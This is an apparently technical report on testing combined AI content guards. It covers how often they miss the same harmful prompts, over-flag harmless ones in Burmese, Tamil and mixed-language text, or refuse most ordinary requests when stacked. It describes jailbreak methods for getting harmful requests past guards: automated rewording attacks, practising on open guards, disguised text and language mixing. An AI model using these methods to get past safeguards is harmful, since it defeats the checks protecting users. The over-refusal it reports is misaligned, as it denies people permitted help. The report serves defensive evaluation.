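It is hard to find published studies that compare a mix of vendors' guards with the best single guard at the same false-alarm rate. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) comes close. Its system, RouteGuard, sends messages to guards that specialise in particular kinds of harm, and it consistently outperformed single general guards on human-relabelled items from nine datasets. This supports using specialists, but it doesn't show that they need to come from different vendors.

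Majority voting is a riskier way to combine guards. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 general language models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

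Guards have an advantage over these models because a deployer can block every item that at least one guard flags, without having to know which guard is right. A majority vote loses this advantage, and weak guards can make it much worse than the best guard alone, even if their errors are independent. In Young's test, Qwen3Guard failed on 18% of the harmful prompts, Nemotron on 55% and ShieldGemma 9B on 68%. If their errors were independent, a majority vote of the three would fail on about 46%.

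Blocking every message that any guard flags also blocks more harmless messages. On the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, any pair that includes Qwen3Guard in its stricter setting would flag at least the 46% of harmless prompts that it flags alone. Measuring guards separately may also underestimate how many harmless messages a combination blocks. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests, a full set of seven safeguards refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from measuring each safeguard separately. Some of those safeguards change the prompt or the assistant's behaviour, so two guards that only attach labels should be more predictable. The deployer still needs to run both guards on the same harmless items and count the pair's false alarms.

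## Testing whether an attack on one guard works on another

Counting what both guards miss in ordinary traffic shows how they handle users who aren't trying to get past them. An attacker, though, can try hundreds of versions of a harmful request and keep whichever gets through. If one guard is an open model, the attacker can also download it and practise in private, where the deployer can't see the failed attempts.

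An attack transfers when an input made to get past one guard also gets past another. If an attacker has found a version of every harmful request that gets past guard A, the pair blocks only the versions that guard B catches. Two guards that rarely miss the same ordinary messages could still be open to the same attacks, so transfer needs its own test.

### Three questions about guards under attack

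Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

1. Can an attacker get the same harmful requests past each safeguard, if free to reword them for each one?
2. Does the same prompt get past both safeguards?
3. What gets through the assembled system when the attacker works against all of it at once?

Two guards can both be vulnerable to the same request even if no prompt tried so far gets past both. An attacker might get the request past guard A with one wording and past guard B with another, while each guard catches the wording that got past the other. The attacker might still find a third wording that gets past both.

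The formula for the joint miss rate applies only to the second question. Alotaibi and Ahmed admit that in an earlier version of their paper they measured the first but described safeguards that "fail on the same inputs".

### A study of seven safeguards

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards on Vicuna 7B, an open language model from 2023. One was a guard model with 8 billion parameters, and the other six included text filters and detectors that read Vicuna's internal state. An automated attacker, which was told which safeguard it faced, tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests. It attacked each safeguard separately, three times.

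Among the 15 pairs that didn't include the guard model, the correlation between the requests that got through ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. The researchers also attacked the model three times with no safeguard, and the results of those runs had an average correlation of 0.620 with each other. Five pairs scored higher than this, but by at most 0.026, which is less than the difference of up to 0.094 between the three estimates behind the average. So no pair was clearly more correlated than repeated attacks on the unprotected model. This doesn't mean that the safeguards fail independently, because the same requests tend to get through whichever safeguard is used.

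The six pairs that included the guard model had correlations between 0.014 and 0.110, but these low values aren't evidence of independence. In the pair with the highest correlation, the guard let through only 3% of attacks and the text filter let through 72%. With rates that far apart, the correlation can't exceed about 0.11, so that pair was at its maximum. This suggests that nearly every request that got past the guard also got past the filter.

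The first attacker had a 3% success rate against the guard, trying a median of 720 prompts per request. The second used a different search method and tried a median of only 24. It succeeded much more often than the first against the guard, but much less often against the other six safeguards.

| Safeguard in place | High-volume attacker succeeded | Low-volume attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
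| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that 81% of the low-volume attacker's attempts against the guard failed, but 78% failed with no safeguard, so the guard seems to have stopped very little. This comparison slightly understates the guard's effect, because attacks on a safeguard started from prompts found with no safeguard in place and so had more chances to succeed. A deployer who had tested only with the high-volume attacker would have thought the guard nearly unbeatable.

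Against the high-volume attacker, all seven safeguards together let through 7 of 300 attempts, while the guard, the strongest of the seven, let through 9 on its own. That difference is too small to show that the other six helped. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard, and no pair let through less than its stronger member did alone.

Combining the results of separate tests would have overstated the protection from using both filters together. For two text filters that blocked almost none of the attacks, 65% of requests got past both when each filter was tested separately. When the attacker faced both filters at once, it succeeded on 72%, the same as against the stronger filter alone. A likely reason is that each run of the attack fails by chance on a somewhat different set of requests, so comparing two runs makes it look as though each filter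 blocks attacks the other misses. A deployer who combined two vendors' separate attack reports would overestimate the protection in the same way.

The study included only one guard classifier, so it doesn't measure whether guards from different vendors fail together. It also used two language models from 2023 and single messages rather than conversations. Its method, especially the repeat attacks on an unprotected model, can still be applied to a pair of vendors' guards.

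### How to read a transfer matrix

Researchers usually report transfer in a table called a transfer matrix. Each row is a set of prompts made against one guard, each column is a guard that judges them, and each cell gives the share of prompts that got through. The diagonal shows direct attacks, where a guard judges prompts made against it, and the other cells show transfer to a different guard.

Here is part of Alotaibi and Ahmed's matrix, with an extra row and column for the unprotected model. Each figure is the share of 100 prompts that produced a harmful answer.

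| Prompts made against | Text filter | Guard model | No safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text filter | 68% | 2% | 68% |
| Guard model | 78% | 3% | 78% |
| No safeguard | 76% | 1% | 76% |

The filter blocked none of these prompts, as its column is identical to the one for no safeguard. Without the no-safeguard column, a reader would conclude from the 78% that got through that attacks on the guard transfer very well to the filter. A high transfer rate may only mean that the second guard was already weak.

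*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) tests transfer between general language models and counts only prompts that had already succeeded against the first model. Some of its highest transfer rates, up to 88%, are for tiny models with about 130 million parameters, which may answer many harmful requests without any attack. The rates also depended heavily on the attack method, so a matrix of transfer rates is specific to the attack used as well as to the models tested.

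High block rates can be misleading too. When Alotaibi and Ahmed repeated the study on Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily, one detector blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts. Almost as many harmful answers got through as with no safeguard, because most of the prompts the detector blocked would have failed anyway.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, use two controls that help with these problems. They count only items that every system handled correctly before the attack, and they divide the transfer rate by the success rate of a direct attack on the same target. The second control matters because a low transfer rate may only mean that the target is hard to attack by any route. Both controls apply to guards, although the paper's findings about shared weaknesses don't, because the study covered image classifiers and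 expressly left out detectors.

The invented example below shows a simplified version of both controls. It gives the number of 100 harmful requests that get past each guard.

| Version of the request | Past guard A | Past guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 60 |
| Made against A | 90 | 65 |
| Made against B | 30 | 95 |

The attack on A got 65% of the requests past B, and the attack on B got 30% past A. If each guard still misses the requests it originally missed, this difference comes entirely from B being the weaker guard. B originally missed 60 of the 100 requests, so the attack on A got only 5 of the other 40 past it, or 12.5%. A originally missed 20, so the attack on B got 10 of the other 80 past it, which is also 12.5%. Direct attacks got through on 87.5% of the requests that each guard had originally caught, so transfer was about a seventh as effective in both directions.

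### How well attacks have transferred between guards

The lowest published rates come from guards that check images. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) altered harmless images to make a guard flag them as unsafe, targeting each of four open guards in turn, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. The attacks worked 76% to 86% of the time on the guard they were made for, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the others. They attribute the difference to the guards' vision encoders, the components that turn an image into numbers for the rest of the model. They cite the same source for two of the guards, LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, yet attacks on one rarely worked on the other. This suggests the encoder matters more than the maker, although nobody tested this by swapping encoders within one guard.

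These numbers are encouraging, but the attack wasn't designed to transfer. Shi and colleagues assumed an attacker who wants to disrupt a competitor's guard without affecting their own, so low transfer helped the attacker. An attacker who wanted to fool several guards might achieve higher transfer.

The attack also caused false alarms, which a second guard can make easier to trigger. If a deployer blocks whatever either guard flags, the attacker has to fool only one of them to get a harmless image blocked. Adding a guard therefore gives the attacker another target, even if attacks rarely transfer between guards.

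Furniturewala and Zubiaga found higher transfer between text classifiers. They trained small toxicity classifiers and altered statements until those classifiers misjudged them. Then they gave the altered statements to Llama Guard 2, a model more than 60 times larger. On ToxiGen, the set of statements about minority groups, the changes turned a correct verdict from Llama Guard 2 into a wrong one in 8% to 15% of cases, depending on which small classifier was attacked. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call this negligible in the main text of their paper.

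But that figure includes harmless statements. For a deployer worried about misses, the relevant rate is the one for toxic statements alone, which was 31% to 42%. An attacker who practised only on a small classifier could apparently get that share of toxic statements past a guard that would otherwise have caught them. A direct attack on Llama Guard 2 succeeded more often, on about 80% of a mixed set of toxic and harmless statements.

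On Jigsaw, the collection of Wikipedia comments, the overall rate was only 2% to 3%. Llama Guard 2 was already missing most of the toxic comments, so the low rate isn't evidence that it resisted the attack. Of the few it had caught, 19% to 26% seem to have got through after the changes. A weak guard can therefore make transfer look low or high, depending on whether the researchers count items it was already missing.

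The two studies differ in too many ways to show what makes attacks transfer. One used images and caused false alarms, while the other used text and caused both false alarms and missed harmful content. Shared training data is another plausible cause of transfer, since refusal phrases can mislead both WildGuard and GuardReasoner. A published matrix showing how often attacks on each main vendor's current text guard work on the others, with controls for guards that were already weak, would be far more useful to a deployer than either study.

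### Attacks that aren't aimed at any one guard

An attacker doesn't always need to practise on a particular guard. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) tested the image-moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries, using simple changes to images that required no knowledge of the services. All three were vulnerable. A combination of guards therefore isn't necessarily safe just because attacks tailored to one rarely work on another, although the finding doesn't show that the same image got past all three.

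Text guards have a similar problem. *TRACE* tested 18 guards against ten types of attack and found that one way of disguising text hurt them most. The table gives F1 scores for two of the strongest guards. (PolyGuard is a guard model, not the benchmark with nearly the same name.)

| Guard | Final answers, all items | Final answers, disguised | Reasoning, all items | Reasoning, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
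| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | 86% | 35% | 84% | 39% |
| PolyGuard 8B | 84% | 30% | 83% | 15% |

"Reasoning" here is the text some language models write while working towards an answer. F1 also depends on the share of harmful items, so a different mix could explain part of the drop. Even so, a deployer who paired these two guards couldn't count on one to make up for the other's weakness to disguised text. *TRACE* doesn't report whether the two guards missed the same items.

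### What a deployer should commission

An evaluator who knows which guards are in the combination should attack it as a whole. The evaluator should have the exact versions, thresholds and instructions that the live system uses, and should be able to practise on any open guard in the combination. An evaluator who has to guess these details may report that the system held when a better-informed attacker would have got through. Keeping the guards' names secret gives little protection, because an attacker has only a few popular open guards to try.

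The evaluator should attack four arrangements with the same requests and the same number of tries: no guard, guard A alone, guard B alone, and both together. The run with no guard shows how many attacks the language model refuses by itself. Comparing the single-guard runs with the combined run shows whether the pair beats the better guard alone. It also helps to test the prompts that beat each guard on the other, which gives a transfer matrix with little extra work.

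A test needs at least two kinds of attack, because the guard's result changed so much between Alotaibi and Ahmed's two attackers. Each attack should run at least three times, because their first two runs on Llama 2 seemed to confirm the result from Vicuna, and the third removed that support. The attack prompts should also be unpublished, as Young recommends.

The report should state how many tries the evaluator had for each request. All seven safeguards together stopped all 300 attempts on Llama 2, which Alotaibi and Ahmed describe as finding no successful attack within the search budget, not as a success rate of zero. The report should also give the false-alarm rate for each of the four arrangements, measured on the deployer's own harmless traffic. The Llama 2 system that stopped all 300 attempts also refused all 500 harmless prompts the researchers gave it.

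## Testing guards in low-resource languages and mixed-language text

Some users get past guards without trying to, because they write in a language that the guards handle badly. Low-resource languages, such as Burmese, Swahili and Javanese, have little digital text for training AI systems, even if they have tens of millions of speakers. Code-mixed text switches between languages within a message or sentence. A customer in Malaysia might ask, "Boleh tolong check my delivery status? I ordered semalam", which combines English with the Malay for "can you please" and "yesterday".

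Two guards that miss different things in English can still both be weak in another language. The second guard may then be worth its price for a company's English-speaking users but nearly useless for users who speak that other language. Most published tests can't reveal this because they use English. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that tests in other languages are the exception and often find worse performance.

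### Why vendors share weak languages

A guard gets most of its ability to process a language from its base model. Companies train their base models on broadly similar web text, which contains far more English than Burmese, so two unrelated base models may be equally weak in Burmese.

Guard makers then add safety training, for which most labelled examples are in English. Machine translation is an inexpensive way to cover more languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard intended for 100 languages. Its developers translated their training data into 13 high-resource languages, chosen to represent groups of similar ones, and relied on the training to transfer to the rest. Alibaba also used translated text to train Qwen3Guard. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), most multilingual guards depend on machine-translated data, which leaves out the ways people express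 harm in a particular culture. Two guards trained on translated English examples could both lack examples of the same local slang, even if their makers used different translators.

Harm categories written for a general English-speaking audience, such as hate or defamation, also don't specify how a guard should handle local distinctions. In Thailand, for example, insulting the royal family has legal consequences but criticising it is not illegal. Tasawong and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about whether such criticism was safe.

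Tokenizers, which split text into the pieces (tokens) that a model processes, probably add to the weakness. Developers usually build them from mostly English text, so a common English word is often a single token, while a Tamil or Burmese word may break into many, some smaller than a letter. The guard must then recognise threats from fragments it has rarely seen in training, and long messages in these languages reach its input limit sooner. The evaluations below don't separate this effect from the general shortage of text in these languages.

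### The same prompts in English and Burmese

Tasawong and colleagues provide the best data for comparing vendors across languages. Native speakers from seven South-East Asian countries wrote safe and unsafe prompts about local topics, each in English and in a local language. The researchers tested open guards and four commercial services on both versions.

The table shows the results for Myanmar's prompts. The published rates imply 210 harmful and 210 harmless prompts in each language. The miss rates are calculated from the F1 scores and false-alarm rates reported by Tasawong and colleagues.

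| Guard | Misses, English | Misses, Burmese | False alarms, English | False alarms, Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard 8B (Ministral version) | 9% | 43% | 0% | 2% |
| LionGuard-2 | 12% | 83% | 4% | 17% |
| Lakera Guard | 16% | 30% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 25% | 52% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 35% | 35% | 1% | 19% |
| Google Model Armor | 42% | 68% | 3% | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 48% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
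| ShieldGemma 9B | 48% | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 67% | 85% | 0% | 1% |

Eight of the nine guards missed more harmful prompts in Burmese than in English. Llama Guard 4 missed about the same share in both languages, but it flagged 19% of the harmless Burmese prompts, compared with 1% of the harmless English ones. LionGuard-2 flagged 17% of both the harmful and the harmless Burmese prompts, so it could not tell them apart.

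Suppose a company already uses Azure's service and is considering adding OpenAI's. For Burmese, the two services' separate rates are enough to decide whether it should, even though the paper doesn't report which prompts both services missed.

| Of 210 harmful prompts | English | Burmese |
|---|---|---|
| Azure misses | 140 | 178 |
| OpenAI misses | 100 | 210 |
| Both miss | 30 to 100 | 178 |
| Extra prompts caught by adding OpenAI | 40 to 110 | 0 |

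In English, OpenAI's service would catch at least 40 prompts that Azure's misses, and 73 if their misses were independent. In Burmese, OpenAI's service flagged nothing, so adding it to Azure's would catch no more prompts. The correlation between their misses is undefined in Burmese because OpenAI's result is the same for every prompt. Used alone, OpenAI's service does better in English and Azure's does better in Burmese.

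Adding Lakera's guard instead would help in both languages. It missed about 62 of the harmful Burmese prompts, so combining it with Azure's service would catch at least 116 more than Azure's service alone. It raised no false alarms on these 210 harmless prompts, but on a second set, in which people asked for content about local taboos, it flagged 15 of 61 clearly safe Burmese prompts, compared with 2 of the 61 English versions. The deployer would need to check the guard's false alarms on its own traffic before buying.

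An overall miss rate can hide a high miss rate in one language. If 95% of a company's harmful messages are in English and 5% are in Burmese, and Azure and OpenAI miss English messages independently, the pair misses about 34% overall. That is close to the 32% it misses in English, even though it misses 85% in Burmese. Testers need to measure the joint miss rate separately for each language.

### Singlish, Chinese, Malay and Tamil

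Singapore's languages allow guards to be tested on mixed-language text as well as on separate languages. Singlish, an English-based creole widely spoken there, takes words from Malay, Tamil and Hokkien, a Chinese language. In *Lost in Localization*, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark RabakBench by collecting 1,341 Singlish items and translating them into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They ran 13 guards on all four versions.

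The table gives F1 scores for five of the guards.

| Guard | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% |
| WildGuard 7B | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 67% | 0.6% | 18% | 0.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% |
| Perspective | 38% | 50% | 24% | 1% |

WildGuard, Amazon's service and Google's Perspective come from unrelated makers, yet all three caught almost none of the harmful items in Tamil. Because 76.6% of the items are harmful, each guard's F1 score puts bounds on the share of harmful items it caught. In Singlish, WildGuard caught at least 65%, so at most 35% got past all three. In Tamil, Amazon's service caught at most 0.4%, Perspective at most 0.7% and WildGuard at most 1.5%. Even if no two guards caught the same item, at least 97% of the harmful Tamil items got past all three.

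High F1 scores on this benchmark are harder to interpret than low ones. Because so many items are harmful, a guard that flagged everything would score about 86.7%, above the best average of any guard tested (Qwen3Guard's 82%). Qwen3Guard ran in its stricter setting, which caused many false alarms in the English benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. Its similar scores across languages therefore show that it keeps flagging text in these languages, but not that it distinguishes harmful from harmless text equally well in each.

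Llama Guard 4's improvement in Tamil seems to come from overflagging. On the local-topic prompts from Singapore, Tasawong and colleagues found that it flagged 21% of harmless Tamil prompts and none of the harmless English ones. In the set about local taboos, it flagged 21 of 22 clearly safe Tamil prompts and none of their English versions. A deployer who looked only at the RabakBench scores might choose it for Tamil and end up blocking ordinary users.

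Chua and colleagues also drew about 22% of the items from automated attacks on five guards (an earlier LionGuard, Llama Guard 3 and the services from OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft), keeping the items those guards misjudged. This puts the five at a disadvantage against WildGuard and Qwen3Guard. It doesn't explain why Amazon's service scored 67% in Singlish and almost nothing in Tamil, because the Tamil items are translations of the Singlish ones.

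### What is different about mixed text

WildGuard's 79% in Singlish suggests that a guard trained on English can handle borrowed words in mostly English sentences. Its 39% in Malay is a reason to doubt that it would handle a half-Malay message, especially if the harmful part is in Malay. Attackers can also mix languages deliberately, and earlier research cited in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this can weaken a chat model's safety behaviour.

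Different guards can also raise the same false alarms on mixed-language text. In Singlish, "jump down MRT track" (the MRT is Singapore's metro) is a common way to express frustration, but Chua and colleagues found that most guards treated it as a serious sign of self-harm.

A deployer with bilingual users can test for these problems by asking bilingual staff to write each test item once in English, once in the other language, and once in the mixture they would naturally type. If both guards catch the single-language versions but miss the mixed one, the mixing itself is probably the cause. Choosing a guard by detected language is a poor substitute for this test, because a detector that returns one language per message will be partly wrong about mixed messages.

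### Language lists and outside results

Vendors' lists of supported languages help narrow the choice of guards, but they don't guarantee that a guard works well in every language listed. Alibaba says that Qwen3Guard supports up to 119 languages and dialects. The two benchmarks above test eight of them besides English, with fairly good results, but not the other hundred or so. Tasawong and colleagues used general prompts translated by people and measured AUPRC, which scores how well a guard ranks harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. Qwen3Guard scored 94.1 in English and averaged 90.6 in the seven South-East Asian languages. It could still be weak in one of the seven, since Tamil and Burmese were the hardest for the guards as a group.

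Meta lists eight languages for Llama Guard 3, including Thai but not Burmese, Tamil or Indonesian. A language's absence from the list didn't reliably predict failure. On the local-topic prompts, the guard did about as well in Thai (64% missed) as in English (68%), and its misses doubled in Burmese, as the list would suggest. But it also did as well in Indonesian as in English, missing 39% in each, and only slightly worse in Tamil.

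Amazon's documentation lists English, French and Spanish for the older "Classic" tier of Bedrock Guardrails and more than 60 languages for the "Standard" tier, introduced in 2025. Chua and colleagues used every system's default settings, and the near-zero scores in Chinese and Tamil are what one would expect from the older tier. Existing customers could be using that tier without realising that it offers little protection outside those three languages.

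Second-hand descriptions can also be wrong about which languages a guard supports. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, calls Llama Guard 3 an English-only model. Its results still support the wider concern that guards work less well in other languages, since every model family it tested scored highest in English. Qwen's 8-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of almost 99% in English, and *UbuntuGuard* warns that such scores give a misleading picture of performance in low-resource languages.

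### Evidence against a simple rule

Some AI systems are less safe in English than in other languages. Zhang and colleagues tested 61 model setups from five companies on harmful prompts in ten languages, with ten attempts per prompt. Twenty-two setups gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 setups of xAI's Grok and all 4 of DeepSeek's. GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

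The researchers classified only 2.2% of Grok's answers to the Bengali prompts as signs of incomprehension, which suggests that it usually understood them. Translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier particular prompts became in another language, although native speakers confirmed that a few severe mistranslations had caused extreme results.

These results are for chat models, not guards. They still give deployers a reason to test each product in each language, because the pattern varied more by company than is usually expected for low-resource languages.

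### Setting a threshold for each language

The simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. At the threshold in the table, ShieldGemma 9B missed 91% of harmful Burmese prompts. Yet its AUPRC was 91.7 in Burmese, compared with 98.4 in English and about 50 for random ranking on this set. ShieldGemma gave harmful Burmese prompts higher scores than most harmless ones, but most of those scores were too low to be flagged. Lowering the threshold for Burmese should catch many of the prompts it missed.

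This would do much less for OpenAI's service in Burmese, where its AUPRC was only about 60. It might help in Tamil, where the service missed 98% of harmful prompts but had an AUPRC of 80.4. Deployers should set these thresholds using harmless messages in the language concerned, because a false-alarm rate measured in English doesn't carry over. They also need a guard that returns a score.

### Translating everything into English

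Another option is to translate each message into English and screen the translation. The Myanmar prompts give a rough upper limit for this approach, because the people who wrote them also wrote the English versions. If the translations were as good as those versions, OpenAI's service would catch 110 of the 210 harmful prompts instead of none, and Azure's would catch 70 instead of 32.

Real translators do worse, particularly on harmful text. Chua and colleagues report that most standard translation models mistranslate slang or soften toxic content because of built-in safety filters. If the translator removes a threat, every guard that screens its output receives harmless text.

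The two guards in the earlier example independently miss 20% and 30% of harmful English messages, so both miss the same 6%. If a translator removes the harmful meaning from 10% of harmful messages before the guards see them, both guards miss those messages, plus 6% of the remaining 90%. The joint miss rate rises to 15.4%, and the correlation between the guards' misses rises from zero to about 0.23. Adding more guards after the same translator cannot bring the joint miss rate below 10%.

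A deployer can avoid depending entirely on the translator by running one guard on the original message and another on the translation. For a Burmese message, for example, Lakera's guard could screen the original while OpenAI's service screens the English translation. If the translator softened the message, one guard would still check the original wording. This arrangement adds the translator's delay and cost, and mistranslations could cause false alarms.

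Automatic checks of translation quality may fail in the same languages as the guards. Chua and colleagues used an OpenAI model to score how closely each translation matched the Singlish original in meaning. Translations approved by human experts scored about 67 in Chinese and 73 in Malay but only 31 in Tamil. The low Tamil score probably reflects the scoring model's weakness more than the experts' work, so a deployer who relied on such scores could reject good Tamil translations or miss bad ones. People who know the language need to read a sample of the translations.

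### Local guards and local test sets

A guard trained on local data can be a good second guard, but only for the languages it learned well. In tests by Tasawong and colleagues, LionGuard-2, which was built for Singapore, caught 74% of harmful Malay prompts, while Llama Guard 3 caught 49% and OpenAI's service caught 22%. LionGuard-2 also flagged 11% of harmless Malay prompts, while the other two flagged none. Llama Guard 3 had the higher AUPRC in Malay (96.9 against 89.1), so lowering its threshold might work better than adding the local guard. In Tamil, another of Singapore's official languages, LionGuard-2 caught 35% of harmful prompts and flagged 23% of harmless ones, which is not much better than chance.

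Training the base model on more regional text may help with local norms. Tasawong and colleagues told three general models to consider the customs of the relevant country when judging prompts about local taboos. SEA-LION, a version of Google's Gemma trained on a large amount of South-East Asian text, improved by 7.3 AUPRC points in the local languages. Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o got slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the instruction works only for a model that already knows the region. But they didn't test the instruction on the ordinary version of Gemma, which had scored about the same as SEA-LION when neither was given it, so the extra text may not explain the improvement.

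Native speakers are the best source of test items, though their labels need care. On the prompts about local taboos, guards' AUPRC scores fell by about 36 points even in English, which Tasawong and colleagues attribute to a lack of cultural knowledge. But part of the fall occurs because only about 22% of these prompts count as harmful, compared with half in the other sets, and AUPRC tends to fall when harmful items are rarer. The researchers also counted prompts as safe when annotators couldn't agree on them. Without those disputed prompts, Llama Guard 3's average AUPRC rises from 56.7 to 89.9 in English and from 45.1 to 78.4 in the local languages. The gap between English and the local languages stays at about 11 points, so the disputed prompts don't explain it.

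A test set in the local language alone can't measure that gap, because its prompts may be harder than the English ones. Zhang and colleagues note this limit in LinguaSafe, a 12-language benchmark in which some prompts were written by native speakers and have no matching versions in other languages. Tasawong and colleagues avoided the problem by having the same person write both versions.

Qualified annotators can be hard to find. Tasawong and colleagues hired 50 at $18 an hour, but left out Laos and Cambodia, among other countries, because they found nobody there who met their requirements. A deployer that can't find annotators for a language can't establish whether a second guard adds any protection in it. The deployer could limit what the assistant does in that language, or send riskier conversations to staff who speak it, until it has enough labelled messages to run the test.

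## Adding a guard that reads a written policy

If another ordinary guard can't close a gap, a deployer can add a policy-following guard. This kind of guard receives the deployer's written rules with each message and judges the message by them. For example, if both existing guards ignore investment advice, the deployer can write a rule about it. It is less clear whether a policy-following guard makes different errors from ordinary guards on the harms they already cover.

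### How it differs from a fixed-category guard

The maker of a fixed-category guard decides what counts as harmful before training, labels thousands of examples under its own policy, and trains the guard on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a classifier trained this way is not given the policy itself. It has to infer the rules from what the unsafe examples have in common, and changing the rules means retraining it.

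With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer supplies the rules each time. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the process:

1. The deployer writes a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and short examples close to the line.
2. The deployer's software sends the policy as the system message (the part of the input meant for standing instructions) and the content as the user message.
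3. The guard writes out its reasoning, which the deployer can read. A setting of low, medium or high controls how much it writes.
4. The guard returns a verdict in the format that the policy specifies. This can be a single 0 or 1, or a record that also names the broken rule and gives a short reason.

Mistral's Shieldstral, released in August 2026, leaves out the third step. The deployer sends an instruction about context and strictness, a yes/no question such as "Does this content promote physical violence?", and the content. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, explain how the model turns this into a score. It computes one number for the answer "yes" and one for "no", then combines them:

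score = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the number for "yes" is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73. This is above the default threshold of 0.5, so the guard flags the content. The deployer can change the threshold, as with other guards that return a score.

### Custom rules and reasoning are separate features

Vendors often offer custom rules and written reasoning together, but a guard can have either one without the other.

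| Guard | Maker | Applies the deployer's rules | Writes out reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI | Yes | Yes |
| DynaGuard | University of Maryland, Capital One | Yes | Optional |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | NVIDIA | Yes | Optional |
| Shieldstral | Mistral | Yes | No |
| GuardReasoner | National University of Singapore and others | Not its main purpose | Yes |
| Llama Guard 4 | Meta | No | No |

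Shieldstral shows that a guard can follow new rules without reasoning in text. Calvi and colleagues at Mistral tested several guards on 52 narrow categories of harm they had designed separately from the training categories. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard had the highest F1, at 94.1%, but Shieldstral reached 91.3% with 3 billion parameters and a one-word answer.

That test pairs each question with some text that matches it and some that is harmful in a different way. For example, the correct answer to a question about physical violence is "no" when the text describes a kidnapping. This measures how precisely a guard applies a rule, but a deployer who wants to block both kinds of text may not need that precision. Language models also wrote and checked the items, and the team discarded any that failed the check, so few ambiguous cases are likely to remain.

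A guard that accepts written rules still needs specific training to follow them. When Mistral's team trained their model only on public safety data, it missed 54% of the items that broke the new rules. Adding pairs of texts that broke one rule but not a similar one reduced misses to 5%, but also lowered precision from 91% to 76%. Blending several trained versions of the model gave 14% misses and 92% precision. ShieldGemma accepts written rules, but it flagged a third of ordinary business questions when the Bloomberg researchers added their own categories.

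Evidence on whether reasoning makes guards more accurate is mixed. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) cites earlier research in which reasoning helped guards learn from fewer examples and handle unfamiliar content. But it also notes that reasoning guards don't consistently outperform guards that don't reason. The researchers had a reason to stress this, since they were proposing a new reasoning guard.

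### What OpenAI's own tests show

OpenAI gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an item as correct only if the verdict was right under every policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports accuracies of 46.3% for the larger model and 43.6% for the smaller one. OpenAI made both from general models, which scored about 32%.

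These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. If a test used five policies and a guard was right 86% of the time on each, with independent errors, it would get all five right on only about 47% of items. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so the accuracy per policy is unknown.

On two public tests, the larger model did no better than the smaller one. Both had an F1 of 82.9% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, and on ToxicChat the smaller model was slightly ahead, at 79.9% against 79.3%. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For a common harm with plenty of labelled data, a fixed-category guard may therefore be the better choice.

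### Why one benchmark found that it missed three quarters of unsafe prompts

In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark of 14 guards, gpt-oss-safeguard caught 24.9% of unsafe prompts, fewer than any other guard except a small hate-speech classifier. Its catch rate varied greatly with the source of the prompts.

| Source | Unsafe prompts | Caught by gpt-oss-safeguard | Caught by WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
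| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 103 | 81% | 100% |
| StrongREJECT (harmful requests) | 154 | 83% | 100% |
| BeaverTails (questions to a chatbot) | 11,553 | 36% | 93% |
| RealToxicityPrompts (text scored for toxicity) | 31,583 | 20% | 67% |

RealToxicityPrompts supplies 73% of the unsafe prompts, so it largely determines the overall figure. It is a poor test of a policy-following guard because its labels come from automatic toxicity scores, not from anyone applying the policy. Each score averaged the toxicity of the prompt and the text that originally followed it. The benchmark gave the guards only the prompts, so some items could be labelled unsafe because of words the guards never received.

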